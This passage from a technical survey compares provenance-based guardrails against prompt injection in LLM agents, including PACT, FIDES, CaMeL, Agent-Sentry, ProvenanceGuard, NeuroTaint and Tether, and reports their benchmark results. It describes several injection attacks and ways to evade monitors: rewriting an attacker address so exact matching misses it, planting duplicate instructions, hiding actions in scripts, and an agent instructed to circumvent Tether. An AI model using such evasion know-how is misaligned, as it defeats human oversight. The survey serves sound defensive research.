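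Both verdicts depend on the tags being right. The model writes boss@company.com after reading the page, but the monitor must still attribute the address to the user. PACT's formal rule takes this attribution as given, though a deployed monitor has to infer it.

### Exceptions with a limited scope

Suppose the user asks the agent to email "my manager" and the agent finds the address in the company directory. The address has the level TOOL_OUTPUT, which is below USER, so the monitor blocks the email. The contract can name a trusted procedure, such as a confirmation by the user, that issues a certificate for the address. The certificate states which condition failed (*r*), which procedure is vouching for the value (*s*), which roles the exception covers, and the highest trust level it may grant (*τ*ᵐᵃˣ). The value then gets a new tag:

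- new tag = ⟨*O*(*v*) ∪ {*s*}, min(*τ*ᵐᵃˣ, *τ*ᶜᵉʳᵗ(*s*)), *B*(*v*) without *r*⟩

Here *τ*ᶜᵉʳᵗ(*s*) is the most trust that this procedure can grant. The directory stays in the list of origins, so a later rule that forbids that origin still applies. If the certificate covers only targets, the same string cannot be used as a command. Prudentia's endorsement is much broader, since one approval makes every instruction in an email trusted.

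### Why one label for the call is not enough

Fan and colleagues prove that some tasks need rules for individual arguments. They compare PACT with a flat monitor, which gives each tool one label, High or Low, and makes one decision about the whole call. It blocks a call if the tool is High and any argument falls below a fixed trust level. The proof uses the two runs above:

- in the benign run, the recipient comes from the user and the body from the page
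- in the attacked run, the recipient and the body both come from the page

If send_email is High, the monitor blocks the benign run because of the body. If it is Low, the monitor allows the attack. Changing the fixed trust level does not help, because the least trusted argument has the same level in both runs:

- min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL
- min(EXTERNAL, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL

A monitor that judges a call only by its least trusted argument must therefore give both runs the same verdict, just as a stateless check had to treat the two uploads of report.txt alike. PACT distinguishes the runs because it checks the recipient against USER and the body against EXTERNAL.

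The theorem rules out only flat monitors of this kind. A stateless policy written for the request, like Conseca's, could also distinguish the two runs, because the user named the recipient.

A companion theorem concerns how detailed the contracts are. PACT has four levels of precision:

- **L0** treats the call as one unit and blocks it if any argument is below TRUSTED.
- **L1** applies one threshold to all the arguments.
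- **L2** applies a separate threshold to each role.
- **L3** adds exceptions by certificate.

Fan and colleagues prove that each finer level blocks no more calls than the one before and still keeps untrusted sources out of every argument that the coarser contract protected. For the step from L1 to L2, the proof holds only if L1's single threshold is at least as strict as every threshold that replaces it. If L1 accepted anything from the user while L2 required TRUSTED for credentials, L2 would block a user's password that L1 allowed.

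In a test with perfect provenance, the monitor blocked every attack at all four levels. It allowed 8.3% of the benign cases at L0, 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. The L0 figure is low because even an address the user typed has only the trust level USER, which is below TRUSTED.

### Whether FIDES and CaMeL are whole-call systems

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues label each argument of a tool call separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues instead describe FIDES and CaMeL as systems that assign trust to whole tool calls, and use this to explain why both should perform worse than PACT. That description doesn't match the original design of either system.

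CaMeL also tags individual values, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. Ameur and colleagues likewise list it as working at the level of values in their comparison of designs. The faulty policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* that overlooks the recipient could exist only in a system with separate tags.

The description fits some of FIDES's policies better than it fits the system's design. Costa and colleagues' basic rule for consequential actions joins the label of the call with the labels of all its arguments and requires the joined label to be trusted. That rule would block the benign email. The main policy in their AgentDojo tests ignored the labels on arguments.

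*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* credits PACT with showing that whole-call trust is too coarse. FIDES had already distinguished whole-call trust from per-argument trust a year earlier, so PACT's contribution is narrower. It adds a proof, a set of roles that applies to any tool, and a way to check arguments after the model has read untrusted text. FIDES can't do that last check because it gives anything the model writes the label of the model's context. PACT is more permissive here, but it depends on guessing correctly where each argument came from.

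FIDES labels the decision to call a tool as well as the arguments, so it can stop an injected page from triggering a dangerous call whose arguments are all trusted, a case PACT leaves out. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also requires authority for both the call and each protected field.

### Seventeen cases with perfect provenance

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 scenarios involving email, messaging, files, code, calendars and calls to other services. They gave the monitors the true source of every value. The team wrote its own versions of the FIDES and CaMeL checks, and says it is comparing enforcement methods rather than the full systems. The reported error counts are consistent with nine benign cases and eight attacks.

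| Monitor | Benign cases allowed (utility) | Attacks blocked (security) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| FIDES, re-implemented | 6 of 9 (66.7%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| CaMeL, re-implemented | 3 of 9 (33.3%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| PACT at L2 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |

PACT's perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up. Each attack in this suite tries to fill an authority-bearing argument with untrusted content, which PACT's rule forbids. With correct roles and sources, the monitor could fail only through a programming error. The test confirms that the rule works on mixed calls, but it doesn't measure how well PACT would handle an attacker who exploits a wrong tag.

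The results for the other two systems depend heavily on how Fan and colleagues rebuilt them. Their version of FIDES missed attacks in which values from tools reached authority-bearing arguments. The original FIDES could block these attacks if its policy required trusted arguments and the tool results were labeled untrusted. With PACT's thresholds and the same perfect labels, the original's check could also distinguish the benign email from the attacked one.

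Fan and colleagues also tested PACT on 50 controlled scenarios, 25 attacks designed with knowledge of the mechanism, 30 attacks created after they had finalized the contracts, and 75 runs with up to 20 steps. PACT made no errors. It also made none on 25 scenarios from healthcare, online shopping, social media, software operations and smart homes. On those 25 scenarios, the re-implemented FIDES and CaMeL blocked all 11 attacks but allowed only 5 and 2 of the 14 benign cases, respectively. These tests make it less likely that the 17 cases were a lucky selection, but the 25 scenarios from new domains still had manual annotations.

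### Five models on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo tests are closer to real use because software drafted the contracts and inferred the sources. The table converts the published percentages into counts. Each cell gives the user tasks completed, out of 97, followed by the injection tasks that succeeded, out of 27.

| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20 / 2 | 19 / 3 | 11 / 0 | 18 / 0 or 1 |
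| Qwen-plus | 59 / 3 | 58 / 4 | 29 / 0 | 44 / 0 or 1 |
| Qwen-max | 45 / 1 | 49 / 1 | 29 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 / 1 | 47 / 1 | 28 / 0 | 41 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 / 3 | 54 / 3 | 30 / 0 | 45 / 0 |
| All five | 227 / 10 | 227 / 12 | 127 / 0 | 185 / 0 to 2 |

Fan and colleagues report inconsistent security figures for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. They give 100% for both models in their main table but 96.3% in their text. The difference is one attack on each model.

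The other security differences are also small, because the undefended models already resisted most attacks. Fan and colleagues define the high-security range as 96% or more, and Qwen-max and Qwen2.5-72B reach it without any guardrail. Adding PACT to these models stops one more attack, but Qwen-max then completes eight fewer tasks and Qwen2.5-72B four fewer.

The FIDES column in PACT's comparison is hard to believe as a measure of FIDES, because it shows 12 successful attacks, compared with 10 for no defence. In Costa and colleagues' tests, no attack broke the policies that FIDES enforced. The version in PACT's comparison probably did not apply equivalent policies.

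The comparison of completed tasks is more convincing. Fan and colleagues stress that on the three models they call the strongest (Qwen-max, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini), PACT completes 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, which is 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. PACT also leads on the other two models, and over all five it completes 185 tasks to CaMeL's 127. In an independent result, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's checks halves its utility in AgentDojo's banking application. However, PACT still completes 42 fewer tasks than the agents with no defence, a loss of about 18%.

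### Removing roles and history

Fan and colleagues also removed parts of PACT to find out which ones matter. In one test on AgentDojo, they replaced the roles with a single trust threshold that applied to all arguments. Requiring USER everywhere stopped all the attacks but reduced task completion to 14.4%. Requiring only EXTERNAL gave 18.6% completion and 92.6% security, while PACT with roles gave the same completion rate and 96.3% security.

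These figures appear to come from Qwen-turbo, the weakest of the five models, because PACT's completion rate matches the one from that run. If so, using roles let the agent complete four more tasks than the strict threshold did and stopped one more attack than the loose one. A minimum of EXTERNAL excludes no values, since none can fall below it, and its security score matches that of undefended Qwen-turbo.

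The controlled test has larger differences. It again used perfect provenance:

| Version | Benign cases allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACT | 100% | 100% |
| Without roles | 40% | 100% |
| Without sources from earlier steps | 100% | 80% |
| Without extra policies | 100% | 100% |

The third row concerns attacks that pass a value through an intermediate tool. Suppose the agent fetches a configuration from a web page, has a tool reformat it, and passes the result to deploy_config:

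1. The page has the origin web_fetch and the level EXTERNAL.
2. The reformatted text has the level TOOL_OUTPUT, but its origins still include web_fetch.
3. The contract for deploy_config forbids anything that came from web_fetch, so the monitor blocks the call.

A monitor that examines only the latest step would find a result from an internal tool and might allow the deployment. The example also shows an inconsistency in PACT. Fan and colleagues state that ordinary processing never raises trust, and the merge formula guarantees this, but here the value's trust level rises from EXTERNAL to TOOL_OUTPUT when the reformatting tool returns it. The list of origins catches an attack that the trust level alone could miss, but only if the contract names the right forbidden source.

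Wrong roles also weaken the check. When Fan and colleagues randomly mislabelled half of the roles, PACT still blocked 88% of attacks and allowed 72% of benign cases, with its extra policies turned on. When they labelled every target as content, it blocked only 40% of attacks. When they labelled all content as a target, it blocked every attack but allowed only 40% of benign cases. A program that drafts contracts is more likely to make systematic mistakes than random ones, because it applies the same naming rule to every tool.

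The check itself is fast. Across 100,000 checks, 99% took less than 272 microseconds, and the monitor handled 13,600 to 18,000 per second. These figures include the time to compare levels and sets, but not the time to work out where an argument came from, which may require a call to a language model.

Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for seven days on 280 calls to 15 tools. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 benign calls, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 1.5% for that mix of work. The rate could be much higher for agents that often look up recipients or follow links.

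### A trusted source with the wrong value

A rule based only on an argument's source has to accept or reject all recipients that the agent looks up in the same directory. Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager". The directory contains manager@company.com and legal-team@company.com, and the agent picks the second by mistake. PACT's default for targets rejects both addresses, because a directory result is below USER. If a developer relaxes the contract so that the agent can use the directory, the wrong address passes too.

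Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, adds a second condition:

- an argument is safe if its source is allowed for its role and the user's request authorises its value

A language model turns the request into a list of permitted values, and a hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. The researchers built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted company material. A check on sources alone allowed all 50, and so did their approximation of argument-level provenance rules. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 benign tasks. The researchers did not run PACT itself. Its stricter default would probably have blocked some of these attacks, but also the legitimate lookups.

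A simpler check, which Ameur and colleagues modelled on CaMeL, required each value to appear word for word in the request. It also blocked all 50 attacks but rejected 16 of the 50 benign tasks, because the user had called a person or a server by an everyday name. PACT's default rule for recipients is likely to reject benign tasks in the same way whenever the user does not type the address.

IntentFlow's result depends on correct lists of permitted values, which the benchmark supplied, and on someone keeping the directory of names up to date. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to authority. Its monitor derives permissions from the user's request, with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time, and checks the effects of each call against them. Text the model generates can't widen these permissions, even if it comes from a trusted source.

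## Finding the source of an argument that a language model wrote

PACT's rules for each argument work only if the monitor knows where the argument came from. In an ordinary program, finding this out is bookkeeping. Suppose a program reads a time from an email and converts it to another format:

```
time = email.time
start = to_iso(time)
```

Each line of code names its inputs, so an interpreter can copy the email's label to `time` and then to `start`. A language model works from its whole context, and its output doesn't record which parts it used. Tracing a program's requests to the operating system, as Tether does, can show that the agent opened an email but not that the email supplied a particular argument. The conservative default is to give everything the model writes the label of the whole context, and any more precise label is an estimate.

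Take a case in which the model rewrites what it reads. On Wednesday 7 October 2026, a user asks an agent to add the meeting from Dana's email to the calendar. Dana wrote "How about Tuesday at half past three?", and the host had already put the current date in the context. The model proposes this call:

```
create_event(title="Meeting with Dana", start="2026-10-13T15:30")
```

The start time has two sources, Dana's email and the host's date. A correct PACT tag would list both and have the trust level EXTERNAL, because the email is the less trusted of the two. But neither "2026-10-13" nor "15:30" appears in the email.

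### Matching text

The cheapest method is a text search. The monitor keeps a labelled record of everything the model has read, searches it for the argument's value, and gives the argument the label of the place where it finds a match. Fan and colleagues put this method first in PACT's resolver, the part that assigns sources automatically:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that source.
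2. If it exactly matches a field or identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets the source of that field.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, it gets their merged tag.
4. If the source is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, it gets a low trust level.
5. For any other argument, a language model classifies the source, and the resolver uses a conservative label if the model's confidence is low.

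Exact matching fails when the model rewrites a value. For example, a web page can spell out an address as "eve at evil dot com", and the model may then write it as "eve@evil.com". A monitor can convert common formats before it compares them, and PACE also matches re-encoded secrets, but a developer has to anticipate each conversion.

A match can also point to the wrong source. Suppose the user writes, "Email the summary to boss@company.com, but keep it from legal@company.com until Friday." If an injected page makes the model send the summary to the legal team, the recipient's address exactly matches part of the user's request. PACT's first step would label the address USER, although the page determined the choice. Very short values can also match by chance.

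### Asking the model for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent's model declare the sources of its arguments. The host adds instructions to the system prompt and requires two extra fields for every argument. In one field, the model lists the earlier calls or the user's prompt that supplied the value. In the other, it states whether the value is verbatim, derived or generated. The host removes both fields before it runs the tool. For the meeting, a truthful declaration would name the call that read Dana's email and mark the start time as derived.

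This method relies on the model to report its own sources, even though Sequeira and colleagues assume that injected text may compromise the model during a run. They acknowledge that these reports can be wrong and that an attacker may influence them. In one known error, the model follows an instruction in a retrieved page but attributes the resulting value to the user.

Agent-Sentry therefore compares the declarations with the recorded text. It treats nonexistent sources as unknown. One of its rules raises a warning when the model claims to have copied a sensitive value from a trusted source, but the value appears only in an untrusted result. This rule would miss Eve's spelled-out address because "eve@evil.com" never appears on the page. It would also miss a value that the model falsely claims to have derived rather than copied. Other rules could still react because the address isn't in the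 user's request.

A classifier then uses the declarations to allow the call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry checks the arguments against a list of values from earlier benign runs, and a language model judges whatever remains unclear. Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier, one learned and one rule-based. They built a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, 2,081 of them successful attacks. They also used 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

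| Classifier and the runs used to build it | Test runs | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, new benchmark | Held-out runs from the new benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Rules, new benchmark | Held-out runs from the new benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Learned, new benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Rules, new benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 79.1% | 95.0% |
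| Rules, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, where the researchers built and tested the rules on the same runs. They argue that this gives Agent-Sentry the same access as Progent and CaMeL, whose policies also draw on the benchmark's full specification. The third and fourth rows better indicate how the rules would perform on unfamiliar work. Many AgentDojo requests require the agent to get a payment's recipient and amount from a file, so the sources of a legitimate payment resemble those of an attack.

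None of these figures measures how often the declarations were correct. The language model judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs in the new benchmark and blocked 95.4% of attacks, which is about as good as the full system. The earlier layers mainly save time, reducing the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.073. They also make the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. With an untuned prompt, the judge allowed 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

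Source information can separate cases that a fixed list treats the same. For example, lily.white@gmail.com is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's choice in others. With one policy per agent, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks on the new benchmark but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. Agent-Sentry marks the address as ambiguous when it comes from an untrusted tool result, and the judge then finds no request to email anyone.

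### Looking for support with a second model

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a guardrail that uses a second model to search for evidence of where an argument came from. The model receives the proposed call, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the earlier calls with their results. It first identifies the arguments that should come from the context and sets aside those the agent is expected to compose, such as the body of an email. For each remaining argument, it must find facts from which the value follows. If it can't, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call.

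Evidence can support a value without matching it word for word. If a user owes two months of rent at $850 a month, that supports a payment of $1,700. A payment of $300 is unsupported if the user asked for $30.

ProvenanceGuard also checks whether the tool suits the current step and whether the request allows several reasonable actions. The model isn't given the proposed call for the last check, so it can't simply produce a justification for the agent's choice.

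She and her colleagues tested 11 models as the checker, running each five times on every case. On WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of 62 runs that contained a wrong action, while a direct prompt asking a model to judge the call missed 32.4%. The miss rate varied widely by checker, from 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 51.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of 326 successful runs, compared with 31.2% for the direct prompt.

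In a second test, which used runs from Agent-SafetyBench, the miss rate fell more sharply, from 44.3% to 2.1%. Most of those cases involved vague requests, so they are better evidence for the check on alternative actions than for finding the source of an argument. On the 34 runs without a wrong action, ProvenanceGuard intervened 14.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the direct prompt, but the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real.

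The extra checks also take time. ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

The tests did not include attackers, which limits what they show about prompt injection. ProvenanceGuard accepts evidence from any earlier tool result, including a web page. If evil.com supplies Eve's address, the address counts as supported. The support check can catch a recipient that the agent invented, but to catch this attack it would also have to verify that the evidence came from a trusted source.

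Wang and colleagues distinguish a source that supports an action from one that influences it. A model checking what supports the email to legal@company.com could find the address in the user's message, even though the injected page led the agent to use it. Finding a source that correctly supports a value therefore doesn't establish why the agent chose it.

### Comparing meanings

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that compares the meaning of a tool call with the meaning of earlier sources. It works after the run, on a complete log that includes the model's intermediate reasoning. It first builds a graph of how content entered the context and moved through tools and memory. Then, for each call to a sink, it looks for shared words and compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. It outputs suspected flows from sources to sinks, with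 a confidence score between 0 and 1 on each label.

In the paper's example, hidden text on a web page tells a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in its report. The agent writes that the patient has lung adenocarcinoma and is receiving pembrolizumab. The report repeats no sentence from the note, but the similarity in meaning connects the two.

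Similarity is weaker evidence of origin than an exact copy. If two colleagues describe the same meeting, either message could resemble the agent's summary. A number or an account code also contains too little meaning to compare usefully.

On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. The same project built the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint is designed to find, and excluded images and lookalike characters, which an attacker might use to disguise text. NeuroTaint runs after the fact, so these figures describe its performance as an audit tool, not as a guardrail that stops calls at dispatch.

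### Removing part of the context

A source can influence a call without supplying any of its text. An email might contain nothing that the agent copies, yet lead it to delete a file. To detect this, a monitor can remove the email and test whether the model still proposes the same call. If *a*(*C*) is the argument that the model writes from context *C*, and *E* is the email, the test is:

- *E* influenced the argument if *a*(*C* without *E*) ≠ *a*(*C*)

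When NeuroTaint finds no direct trace of the content, it removes or changes the suspected source and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still make the call. In its example, a search result makes an agent send its findings to attacker.io before running any code. *Ghost in the Agent* says such an attack leaves no data trace in the call, but this call contains the exact web address from the search result, so text matching would also find it.

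Costa and colleagues mention research on carrying labels through model queries. Siddiqui and colleagues do this by dropping or re-running parts of the context to find out which ones affected the output. The output can then have a less restrictive label than the whole context.

The method suits the task of emailing a summary of evil.com to boss@company.com. If the monitor replaces the page with neutral text and runs the model again, the body of the email should change but the recipient should not. The monitor can then label the body as untrusted and the recipient as trusted, as PACT requires. It can also detect the injection that switches the recipient to the legal team's address, because the model should return to boss@company.com once the injection is gone.

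Removing one source at a time can fail when two sources contain the same information. If two emails both give the meeting time, removing either one leaves the argument unchanged, and the monitor may wrongly rule out both as sources. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same instruction in two places. Removing all untrusted text at once avoids the problem, but it still requires another model query. The model may also write a different argument by chance, which would make a trusted value look untrusted.

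### The meeting time under each method

The table shows each procedure applied to the start time in Dana's meeting. The answers follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment.

| Method | Result for 2026-10-13T15:30 | Finds Dana's email? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The value appears nowhere in the context | No |
| The model's declaration | The model names the call that read the email and marks the value "derived" | Yes, if the declaration is truthful |
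| Support from a second model | The model combines the host's date with "Tuesday at half past three" | Probably |
| Similarity of meaning | The monitor compares a timestamp with a sentence | Uncertain, since other messages may also mention times |
| Removing the email | The model has no basis for the time | Yes, unless another message repeats it |

PACT would first try to recognise the date conversion. If that failed, its fallback would depend on the contract. If the contract treated the time as content, a language model would classify the source. If it treated the time as authority-bearing, PACT would give it a low trust level, which happens to be right for an email from outside. If the user had typed "Tuesday at half past three", the same fallback would wrongly give the user's own value low trust.

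### False blocks and missed attacks

The direction of a labelling error determines its effect:

- If the inferred trust is too low, the monitor may block a legitimate call.
- If the inferred trust is too high, the monitor may allow an attack.

Neither error changes the verdict when the argument accepts values from any source, as the body of an email often does.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT's automatic pipeline on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The pipeline was right about roles 87.1% of the time and about sources 77.4% of the time. If the second figure applies to each argument and errors are independent, the pipeline would find every source correctly in only 46% of calls with three arguments:

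- 0.774 × 0.774 × 0.774 ≈ 0.46

Many errors affect arguments with loose requirements, so it doesn't follow that more than half of such calls would get the wrong verdict. PACT made no false blocks in its seven-day trial. The 77.4% figure also doesn't separate errors that add too much trust from those that remove it, the distinction that matters most for security.

In the AgentDojo runs, Fan and colleagues attribute false blocks to wrong roles and find that wrong sources mainly affect runs in which the agent reads the web and then sends email. They consider the most serious remaining error to be a contract that sets too high a trust level for a tool's output. For example, a contract might treat records from a company's support system as reliable internal data, although customers write much of the text. Every value derived from those records could then be trusted too much. PACT has safeguards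 that partly limit the effects of missing contract entries, missing obligations and wrong roles, but none for this mistake.

A controlled test gives a rough idea of how mislabelled roles affect PACT. With 10% of roles mislabelled at random, PACT blocked 94.5% of attacks and allowed 95.5% of benign cases. With 20% mislabelled, it blocked 90.5% and allowed 91.0%. The automatic pipeline mislabels 12.9% of roles, which is between these two settings, though its mistakes are unlikely to be random.

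The tradeoff between conservative and inferred labels is hard to avoid. A context label already includes every source the model has read, so inference can make it more permissive only by ruling sources out. Ruling out the page as the source of boss@company.com lets a legitimate email through, but the attack also gets through if the page is ruled out as the source of Eve's address.

PACT limits this risk by never using its source classifier for authority-bearing arguments. If ordinary code can't identify the source of a recipient, PACT may therefore block a legitimate call. This protection depends on the contract assigning the right role, because a recipient mislabeled as content can reach the classifier and also faces a much weaker trust requirement.

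### Whether the guardrail is still deterministic

Fan and colleagues call PACT a deterministic monitor once the contracts and provenance tags are fixed. This is true of its final check, but the complete process has two parts:

- tag = *ℓ*(context, argument)
- verdict = *g*(tag, contract)

The function *g* always gives the same verdict for the same tag and contract. If *ℓ* uses a language model, it may produce different tags for the same context and argument, and therefore different verdicts. For recipients and other authority-bearing arguments, PACT's resolver uses only ordinary code, so *ℓ* and *g* can both be deterministic even when the label is wrong. In FIDES, both can be deterministic for every argument because ordinary code computes all the labels.

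Agent-Sentry's classifier relies on declarations from a model that has read retrieved text, so an attacker who can't influence the classifier directly can try to make the model declare a false source. This is harder to see because Sequeira and colleagues describe the system's first two layers as deterministic and its classifier as "injection-immune at the point of decision", since the classifier never interprets retrieved text itself.

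Setting a model to give its most likely answer every time makes its labels more repeatable, but it can still repeat a wrong label. Saving the labels is more useful for an audit because an investigator can then reproduce the verdict and identify the label that led to it. This is harder when a judge model decides the whole case. Explaining why the model assigned that label is still difficult.

The security guarantee also changes. Suppose the contracts are correct and an attack works only if an untrusted value reaches a protected argument. Then:

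- chance that the attack passes ≤ chance that the label has too much trust

The right-hand side needs to come from tests in which the attacker tries to mislead the labelling method. Sequeira and colleagues tried three ways of presenting injections and blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of the attacks. Their tests varied the wording but did not specifically try to make the model misreport its sources. Wang and colleagues note that the papers on Agent-Sentry, NeuroTaint and FIDES had not passed peer review at the time of their survey, and they advise more caution about findings in this area than about better-established work on attribution.

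## Keeping labels across files, tool servers and sessions

A label is useful only if the monitor still has it when the agent reads the data again. An agent can save a stranger's text in a file, pass it to a tool that stores it, or summarise it in a memory entry that it reads a week later. In each case the text leaves the model's context, and unless ordinary software stores the label as well, the text looks like any other data when it returns.

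### What the monitor has to store

A full lineage check draws on five kinds of state:

| State | Who writes it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels, for data as it first arrives | The developer, the data's owner or the tool that returns it | The monitor uses a default, which may be too trusting |
| The context label | The host, after every message or tool result | The monitor can't tell whether the model has read anything untrusted or secret |
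| A label for each stored object, such as a file or memory entry | The monitor, whenever the agent saves something | Saved data returns with a default label |
| The derivation record, which links each value to its sources | The monitor or the memory store | Nobody can find the copies and summaries of a source that turns out to be bad |
| Rules for how each tool changes labels | The developer or the tool's publisher | The monitor has to assume that every argument affects the whole result |

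The choice of default matters because developers forget labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version treats a tool without a label as trusted and public. In the article's example, an agent that handles bug reports can read the project's files and post public comments, and a rule limits those comments to public data. If the developer forgot to label the file reader, the monitor would count a file of passwords as public, and the rule would not stop a bug report containing injected instructions from making the agent post it. Microsoft has asked users whether "untrusted" would be a better default.

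*OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for applying one set of safety rules to many different agents, keeps this state in the enforcement software because an agent's own account of where a value came from may be incomplete or inconsistent. The records come from wrappers around tools, the software that controls the graphical interface, and the monitor's own log. If a value bypasses all of these, the monitor has no reliable provenance for it.

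### How Tether labels files

Tether, the monitor that can follow the inventory file through any number of copies, keeps most of this state for agents that run shell commands. Sistla and colleagues write its state as ⟨*T*, *P*, *σ*⟩:

- *T*, the context taint, is the agent's context label.
- *P* is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator.
- *σ* maps every file and network endpoint to a label, with separate entries for attributes such as content and location.

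Tether handles each command in five steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes stay in the layer. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. A tracer records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system.
3. An inference engine translates these calls into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload.
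4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The third step requires some guesswork, because system calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. Tether therefore treats everything a program has read as something that may affect everything it writes afterwards. If the program has read one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy. If it has read several, Tether records that the program combined them. If the program prints anything to the terminal, Tether records a read of every file the program has opened, because the output enters the model's context.

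The main label updates, slightly simplified, are:

- read(*f*): *T* becomes *T* ⊔ *σ*(*f*)
- copy(*a*, *b*): *σ*(*b*) becomes *σ*(*a*) ⊔ the label of *b*'s folder
- write(*f*): *σ*(*f*) becomes *σ*(*f*) ⊔ *T*
- upload(*f*): no label changes

Copying a secret file therefore leaves the context clean, while reading it does not. The table applies the paper's sample information-flow policy to an agent that works with the Sensitive inventory and a public status file:

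| Step | Context taint | Status file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command silently copies the inventory to a backup | Public | Public | allowed |
| The agent uploads the status file to an outside site | Public | Public | allowed |
| A script checks the inventory and prints "no errors" | Sensitive | Public | allowed |
| The agent uploads the status file again | Sensitive | Public | blocked |

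The last upload fails because the sample policy checks the file's label joined with the context taint. A simpler rule in the paper's introduction checks only the file's label and would allow the upload. The stricter rule is safer because an agent that has read a secret could write it into a request. But the user in the original example, who wanted both local checks on the inventory and public status reports, would have to send the reports before running the checks.

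### Tether's results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contain only an ordinary task, and others add a harmful side task. They compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. They tested auto mode both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

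| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest: Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: auto mode | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: auto mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena: Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena: auto mode | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
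| LinuxArena: auto mode with the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether has a clear advantage on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, the judge with the policy missed two attacks but interrupted one-third as many benign runs. Neither version of the judge caught attacks inside scripts, whose effects don't appear in the command.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected system files. Sistla and colleagues think a monitor is right to flag these edits. Another 17 came from commands such as a recursive text search, which opens every file in a folder, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read secrets and blocks its later actions.

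Two features of the test probably make Tether look better than it is. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to refine the policy after running the policy on benchmark traces, so the results don't show how well a first policy would work in a new setting. The runs were also recordings, in which an agent can't respond to a block by trying something else. In a separate test that partly addresses this, the researchers told an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around the monitor in 10 tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name.

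The perfect score covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could model it. For the rest, Sistla and colleagues report two groups:

- 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a judgement about content, such as whether new code in a permitted file is malicious. They consider these beyond any formal monitor.
- A further 36.3% and 71.5% use background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these channels but can't follow data through them.

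The paper does not make clear whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of those outside the main test. If they are shares of all replayable runs, the main results apply to at most 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In the test, Tether wrongly blocked 4.7% of attack-free runs overall. At that rate, if one run in a thousand contains an attack, a thousand runs will produce one correct block and about 47 wrong ones.

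### Databases and background processes

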